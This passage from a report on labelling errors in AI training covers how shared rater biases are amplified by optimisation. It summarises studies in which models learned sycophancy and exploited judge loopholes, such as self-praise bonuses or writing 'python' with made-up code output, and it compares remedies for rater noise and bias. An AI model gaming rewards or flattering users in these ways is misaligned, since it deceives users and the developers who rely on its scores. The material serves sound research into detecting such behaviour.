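| Optimisation strength β | Share of warm hints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference stayed at 55% throughout. More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would only have measured the 55% more precisely. Random error that is independent for each label doesn't have this effect, because it favours warm and plain hints equally often and so gives the model no consistent preference to learn.

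As with lessons, a constant bias wouldn't change how the hints rank. Bias matters when it depends on something the model can change, such as warmth or length.

In practice, the growth would slow if very warm hints began to annoy raters or left too little room for teaching. The reward model would reflect these drawbacks only if the labels included examples of excessive warmth. Labels collected from the original tutor, which was seldom very warm, might include hardly any.

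Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. When optimisation is weak, the change in any behaviour is approximately β times the covariance between that behaviour and the reward in the original model's answers. A behaviour spreads if answers that contain it already tend to score higher. It spreads slowly at first if the original model almost never shows it, because there is little variation to select from.

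Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they had a model write several answers to those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers. On the remaining questions, where the correcting answers scored higher, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

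The theory applies to temporary biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in raters' own state can bias many labels in the same direction, and that a reward model can learn this bias and training can amplify it. If observers all drifted towards being more lenient on the same kind of step, their drift would enter a reward model in this way.

### Experiments with added bias

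In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a setup almost identical to the warm-hint example. One language model scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, self-praise and blessings. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score, using one feature per run.

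In six of eight runs, the model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 of training. The table shows the results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

| Training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| With a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonus for kind phrases removed nearly all the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. A bonus of 0.5 is a large bias, so these losses shouldn't be taken as typical of what human raters would cause. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by another language model, barely changed in some of the affected runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

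Models tended to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it favoured appeared more often in successful answers early in training, presumably because training was already making those answers more common. This is a problem for warmth in tutoring, since good tutors are often warm. Raters can't remove the bias by penalising warmth without also penalising some good teaching.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums with long decimals, which can be checked exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the check. Moderate random errors delayed learning but made little difference to the final result. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word was much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, and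 0.6% when the word was "python".

The words had different effects because they came with different habits. Models that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, though the reward left little pressure to improve. Models that wrote "python" produced something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output. A warm opening in a tutor's turn seems closer to "Certainly", because good teaching can follow it. Praising the pupil instead of asking what went wrong would be closer to "python".

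The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one run, the corrupted check rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both, but the model ended up worse because the errors pushed it steadily in one direction.

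The way a model already behaves helps to determine which bias it finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics with other language models as judges. Some of the judges would accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers calculated each trick's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

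With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The model should find the first trick sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that best fooled the judge came first in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model's earlier training because it almost never used them naturally. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an answer that used a trick was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

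An audit of human step labels could use the same product. Raters' bias toward long turns matters more if the tutor already writes them, and their bias toward rhyming hints can probably be checked later.

### When random errors become fixed

Random error is safe under optimisation only if it is drawn afresh each time. A reward model trains on a finite set of labels and then stays the same, so any random errors it has memorised become fixed biases in its scores that optimisation can exploit. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes this argument. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found the more general pattern in 2023, when they showed that a reward model's score and real quality eventually diverge as optimisation continues.

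In Wu's experiments, randomly swapping preference labels made a reward model's scores follow answer length more closely, even though the swaps did not favor any length. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with no labels swapped and 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels carried no information.

Ordinary tests barely showed the effect of lower levels of noise. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. These scores look low partly because the dataset was already noisy. Its annotators agreed with the researchers who collected it 63% of the time, which would put the accuracy ceiling at about 75% by the earlier formula.

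The average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu treats this as serious damage. Some of it is the shrinkage expected from swapping labels, since 1 − 2*e* falls to one half at 25%, and shrinkage alone doesn't change which answer scores higher.

His next test is stronger evidence of harm. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best. As he swapped more labels, the model trained on unswapped labels scored the chosen answers lower, and at 50% it scored them no higher than answers picked at random. But every reward model, including that one, gave its own chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

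A rising score therefore doesn't show that the model is improving, but a second judge can help explain the rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family. The gap between their scores widens if the model is learning to exploit the training judge, but stays the same if one judge is simply more generous. The comparison fails when both judges give high scores to the same things. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training against a judge that reasons before scoring produced answers that the stronger judge also overrated, and that won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

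## Can better procedures or machine raters improve the labels?

Better procedures can reduce random error and expose drift, often at little extra cost. Models trained on observers' scores can also reduce random error on some items. Neither approach does much to reduce the errors that raters share, and language models add shared errors of their own.

### One label per step or several?

With a budget of 12,000 labels, a project could label 12,000 steps once, or label 4,000 steps three times and take the majority vote. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets up exactly this comparison. For training data, the arithmetic favours single labels. If raters err independently with probability *e*, a set of labels is worth (1 − 2*e*)² times as many perfect ones for detecting a difference between two kinds of step. A majority of three raters errs less often, with probability

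*e*₃ = 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

but each majority vote uses up three labels. The table applies this to the safety researchers' agreement about research proposals.

| Agreement between two raters | *e* | 12,000 steps, one label each | 4,000 steps, three labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (confident preferences) | 0.13 | Worth 6,500 perfect labels | Worth 3,300 |
| 53% (before discussion) | 0.38 | Worth 720 | Worth 520 |

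Labeling each step once works better because training already averages labels over similar steps. Second and third labels on a step mostly repeat that averaging, and collecting them leaves 8,000 other steps unlabeled.

This assumes that new steps cost nothing to produce. At 77% agreement, buying three labels per step becomes a better use of money than buying one when producing a step costs about 2.9 times as much as labelling it once. Long agent runs can cost that much, but they also take longer to read, which makes extra labels more expensive.

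Experiments give partial support for spreading labels over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two strategies at 15 budget settings, and spreading did better in all of them, significantly so in 14. In three collections of dialogue, the first extra label on an item improved predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the next one. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which concerns marking objects in images, concludes that repeated labels may not always help but could be useful when the budget is tight. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes mixing the two strategies by leaving some items unlabelled and giving others one label or several.

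Test sets need repeated labels so that developers can estimate how good the labels are. If a model scores 80% against single labels, nobody can tell how much of the other 20% comes from rater error. Adding items narrows the margin of error, from about ±3.5 points with 500 items to half that with 2,000, but it doesn't show how far label errors lower the score. Three labels on each of 500 items would let the developer estimate that effect, and taking the majority vote would reduce it. Errors in a test set also affect the results of every model tested on it.

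### Overlap and anchor items

Random assignment spreads each rater over models, dates and kinds of step, so that a change of rater doesn't look like a change in the model. Overlap, where two raters label some of the same steps, then shows how much their severity differs. The pairs should rotate, because if A overlaps only with B, and C only with D, the project can't directly compare A with C.

Anchor items are steps that raters re-score without knowing it, like the March hints in the June batch. If a rater's errors have a variance of 1 each time, the change between two scores of the same step has a variance of 2, and the average change over *n* anchors has a standard error of √(2/*n*). With 32 anchors, a half-point shift is two standard errors from zero. Re-scoring 32 steps is a lot of work for one rater, but ten raters who each re-score four anchors could together detect a half-point shift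 that they all share.

Anchors have two weaknesses. Raters may recognise a striking example, and they can score the anchors consistently even if the original standard was wrong.

### Correcting for severity

The simplest correction for lenient or harsh raters subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. It is fair only if lessons are assigned to raters at random. Otherwise, a rater who was given better lessons would look lenient, and the correction would remove real differences in quality.

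The table uses Hardy's breakdown of the variation in the NCTE scores to estimate the possible gain. It treats the lesson as the thing being scored and assumes that the correction removes all differences in rater severity.

| MQI item | Variation due to severity | One rater | One rater, severity removed | Two raters, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 22.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
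| Remediation of errors | 12.4% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Multiple solution methods | 3.9% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Even a perfect correction for rater effects helps less than adding a second rater, but it takes almost no extra work. It may not make the scores more useful, though, as the study of rater effects on CLASS found.

Subtracting an average also misses raters who are merely erratic. A hierarchical rater model estimates bias and inconsistency separately. It assumes that each lesson has a true score ξ on each item, and that the chance of a rater giving score *k* is proportional to

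exp(−(*k* − (ξ + φ))² / 2ψ²)

φ is the rater's bias, negative for a harsh rater, and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If a lesson's true score is 2 out of 3, an unbiased rater with a ψ of 0.5 gives it a 2 about 79% of the time. A rater with the same ψ but a φ of −0.5 gives it a 1 as often as a 2, and a 3 only 1% of the time.

A second level of the model links the true scores to the teacher's skill and the difficulty of the item. Separating the levels prevents the analysis from treating five ratings of one lesson as ratings of five lessons. But the model infers the true score, ξ, from what raters have in common, so it includes any bias they all share in ξ and cannot correct it.

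Hardy extended the model so that a rater's bias could differ between Black and white teachers, and found that one of the certified, regularly calibrated human raters scored Black teachers much more harshly, especially on "lack of clarity". The extended model can therefore help find raters whose labels need review, even where correcting everyone's scores would change little.

### Narrower items and comparisons

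The "Lack of clarity" item left a lot to that rater's judgment. Raters had to consider, among other things, how long pupils were confused or off task, which may reflect classroom management more than mathematics. Splitting such an item into narrower ones should help, and the high kappas for talk moves suggest how much agreement can rise when raters label something definite.

For the hint about sixths, the two raters could use a rubric to record whether the tutor named the next step and whether the pupil had already explained her method. They would probably agree on both. But a developer would still have to decide how to weight those answers when judging the teaching, and that one person's judgment would apply to every label. The disagreement would disappear from the data, but any mistake in the weights would become a bias shared by all the labels.

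Pairwise comparison removes the effect of a rater's severity without a statistical model. A harsh rater marks down both hints, so the harshness cancels out when the rater chooses the better one. Random errors on the two hints don't cancel out, and neither do preferences that raters share, such as a preference for warmth. Comparisons are also hard when the candidates are close in quality, as the safety researchers' near-chance agreement showed.

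### Should raters see segments in order?

Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, tested how the way raters watch a lesson affects their scores. Eight trained CLASS raters scored 40-minute videos of 47 secondary teachers, with three lessons per teacher. Under each of four conditions, two randomly assigned raters scored all the lessons. The table gives the reliability of a teacher's average score across the three lessons and two raters.

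| Viewing condition | Emotional support | Instructional support | Classroom organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-minute segment | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Two 20-minute segments, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Two 20-minute segments, in order | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Four 10-minute segments, in order | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Shuffled segments did best in every column and ten-minute segments did worst, but none of the differences in reliability was statistically significant. Mashburn and colleagues suggest that ten minutes may be too short for a complete, scorable interaction.

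Viewing order had a clearer effect on how raters scored the two halves of a lesson. When raters watched the halves in order, their scores for the two halves correlated at 0.76, 0.64 and 0.74 in the three domains. When they watched other teachers' lessons in between, the correlations fell to 0.47, 0.40 and 0.48. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that raters who watched in order seldom changed their minds after the first half. A second score from the same rater then adds little, so they calculate that it is better to add raters when segments are watched in order, but better to add segments when they are shuffled.

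Both raters who watched 20-minute segments in order also became harsher on emotional and instructional support over the scoring period. The raters who watched shuffled segments ended closer to where they had started. Shuffling spreads the effect of rater fatigue more evenly across teachers, though it has no obvious way of preventing the fatigue itself.

The experiment's main weakness is that each condition had only two raters, who worked in no other condition, so two people with strong first impressions could have produced much of the difference. Changing the order or length of segments also did not clearly affect how well scores predicted pupils' test results, though the necessary data were available for only 14 mathematics teachers.

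The results suggest that someone labeling a step should read the earlier turns but not score them. A rater can't judge the hint about sixths without knowing that the pupil had written 2/5, but a rater who has just scored the earlier turns may carry that impression forward. A project could show the dialogue up to and including the hint, ask for a label on that turn alone, and then move the rater to a different dialogue. This requires more reading per label, and applying results from 20-minute segments to single turns is a guess, because Mashburn and colleagues tested nothing shorter than ten minutes.

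### Models trained on observers' scores

Hardy's main experiment tested whether models could replace some of the observers. Hardy trained five encoders on transcripts of the NCTE lessons. Encoders are language models that convert text into numbers for classification and don't write replies. Each one read about 12 minutes of talk at a time, without speaker labels, and predicted 25 MQI and CLASS scores at once. Hardy compared the encoders with ratings that Wang and Demszky had collected from a GPT model, which they gave three prompts but didn't train on observers' scores.

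The first three columns of numbers show how well a human, an encoder and the GPT model each matched one randomly chosen human rater. The last three show how reliably a single score distinguishes teachers.

| MQI item | Match: human | Match: encoder | Match: GPT | Reliability: human | Reliability: encoder | Reliability: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
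| Imprecise language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Remediation of errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The encoders agreed with a human rater more closely than another human did on all 13 MQI items. This is possible because training averages out the raters' individual errors. By a rater-equivalence calculation, the encoders would match roughly four human raters combined on remediation and ten on explanations.

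Yet the encoders' explanation scores had an estimated reliability of zero for telling teachers apart. Hardy infers that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores, without measuring the quality of the teacher's explanations. They couldn't separate a teacher's explanation from a pupil's, and their reliability was also zero on the item for pupils' explanations, where humans reached 0.25. The estimate of zero is probably too low, because the test set contained only a tenth of the transcripts. The encoders were more reliable than humans on 8 of the 13 items.

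Hardy then checked whether humans and models were measuring the same thing. Random error weakens any correlation between two sets of scores, and the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability)

Hardy compared the human score from one lesson with the model's score from a different lesson by the same teacher, so that the quirks of a single transcript couldn't make the two scores agree. Correcting for unreliability means dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.13 and 0.10, the divisor is 0.114, so an observed correlation of 0.08 becomes 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.05 becomes only 0.44, so small errors in the inputs can greatly change the corrected correlation.

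After correction, the encoders' ratings agreed with human ratings on most items. The GPT ratings still didn't, which suggests that noise alone doesn't explain their poor match. The correction couldn't be applied to the encoders' explanation scores because it would have required dividing by zero.

The hierarchical rater model also revealed racial bias in the models. On average, the GPT ratings were 0.62 standardised units harsher towards Black teachers than white teachers. Hardy suspects this is because the model was less familiar with African-American English. The encoders did better on the four items in the table, but all of them were biased against Black teachers on "developing generalisations". Top scores for that item were rare, so the encoders probably learned from a few unrepresentative examples. On the same item, the encoders agreed with human raters more (0.33) than the humans agreed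 with each other (0.19), so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the bias.

Hardy estimated how reliable scores would be if an administrator watched 15 minutes of a lesson and models read the whole transcript. On some items, combining three encoders with one administrator who visited two lessons would produce scores as reliable as those from two administrators who visited five lessons each, or ten visits in total. Adding the GPT ratings would have made the human scores less reliable, because most of the variation in the GPT ratings had nothing to do with the teacher.

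The saving is a projection from variance estimates, and Hardy says the encoders shouldn't yet be used in practice, even with a person involved. The encoders also learned from human scores, so they would copy any bias the raters had on average. The risk is greater for CLASS, where the study had only 19 raters and one score per lesson.

### Do language models recognise teaching that works?

Matching observers' scores is useful only if those scores track something that matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts from the same study on seven tasks, using three prompts. They compared the ratings with experts' scores and with the teachers' value-added, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of lesson pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

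The models agreed with one another more than they did with the experts. Each model's scores for different items were also more strongly correlated than the experts' scores were, which looks like a halo effect. Models whose scores were closer to the experts' did not track pupils' learning any better, and in many cases they tracked it less well.

Combining models made the mismatch with learning worse. Hardy and Kim weighted each model's vote by its score on a test of teaching knowledge. For remediation of errors, the median τ with learning fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for the weighted groups. When they kept only the lessons on which all the models in a group agreed, τ for behaviour management fell below −0.2. Averaging removed the models' individual errors but left the error they shared. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better than comparable models built without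 it, and the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in the mismatch.

These results call for some caution. Value-added covers a whole year, but the models rated one short stretch of a lesson. Hardy and Kim compare this to predicting a baseball pitcher's record from a few innings. The experts' own scores correlated only weakly with learning (τ of 0.02 to 0.12), and remediation, where the combined models appeared to do so badly, was among the lowest. Hardy and Kim also scaled the correlations up to allow for noise in value-added, so the raw correlations are weaker.

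The experts had also watched video. Fong and colleagues, who scored Hong Kong preschools from transcripts, expected AI to match people best on instructional support, because a transcript shows only part of a classroom's emotional climate and organisation. Hardy and Kim included trained encoders to check that the transcripts contained enough information for the task.

Models have also improved since these tests, but AI still matched people poorly on some CLASS dimensions in Fong and colleagues' more recent comparison, and Fable 5 fell well short of human agreement on the research proposals. Models are particularly weak at judging between close candidates. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges' correlations with human judgments were low whenever the systems they compared were similar in ability. Training usually involves choosing between answers from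 one model, which are even more similar.

### Panels of models and models that check labels

A panel of model judges provides less evidence than its size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated, as are the errors in step labels from a single rater. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

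*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. A developer who uses several models as raters should therefore measure how often they are wrong on the same items before counting their votes.

Asking models to check labels may work better, but the best-looking result has a flaw. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 1,881 utterances from online mathematics tutoring, then reviewed their own labels or another model's. Agreement with the reference labels (kappa) rose by 58% overall and by 37% on average when one model checked another, though some pairings reduced it.

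To create the reference labels, one researcher and Gemini each labelled every utterance. Where they differed, a second person chose between the two labels without knowing whose was whose. Because the reference was built from these labels, Gemini's original labels matched it about 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the researcher's. Mistakes that Gemini and the researcher both made stayed in the reference, so a model that repeated them would get credit.

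*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of a model rater's errors come from ambiguity in the task, which is useful to know before trying to improve the model. Two new people label items using the model's instructions, and their labels and the model's are compared with the reference labels. If people miss by one category on 20% of items and the model does so on 30%, the method attributes 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, of the model's errors to ambiguity. Those errors make up 12% of items, and the method attributes the errors on the other 18% to the model itself.

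The split is rough. If people and the model both missed on 20% of items, it would attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself, although ambiguity might explain them all. But the test takes little work, and it can stop a developer from pushing a model to agree with labels more closely than the task allows. Xu and colleagues warn that beyond that point the model may just be learning the labellers' noise and biases.

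### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Random error | Drift | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| More raters per step | Reduces it | Reduces only drift that differs between raters | No effect |
| More steps with one label each | Averages out in training | No effect | No effect |
| Random assignment with overlap | Separates severity from quality | Reveals drift that differs between raters | No effect |
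| Hidden anchor items | Measure it | Detect it, even if all raters share it | Detect only changes in it |
| Correction for severity | Reduces it somewhat | Helps only if the correction varies over time | No effect |
| Shuffled order | Reduces carryover between segments | Spreads it more evenly | No effect |
| Narrower items | Reduce it | Probably reduce it | May move it into the rubric |
| Pairwise comparison | Removes differences in severity | Removes drift in general severity | No effect |
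| Trained encoder | Reduces it greatly on some items | None while the model is unchanged | Copies it from the raters |
| Panel of language models | Reduces it up to a limit | None while the models are unchanged | Adds the models' own |

A fixed model doesn't drift, so it can also help detect drift in human raters. If human scores rise by half a point over six months while the model's scores for the same steps stay level, either the raters have become more lenient or the dialogues have improved in a way the model doesn't detect. Having the raters score a batch of old anchor items would show which explanation is right.
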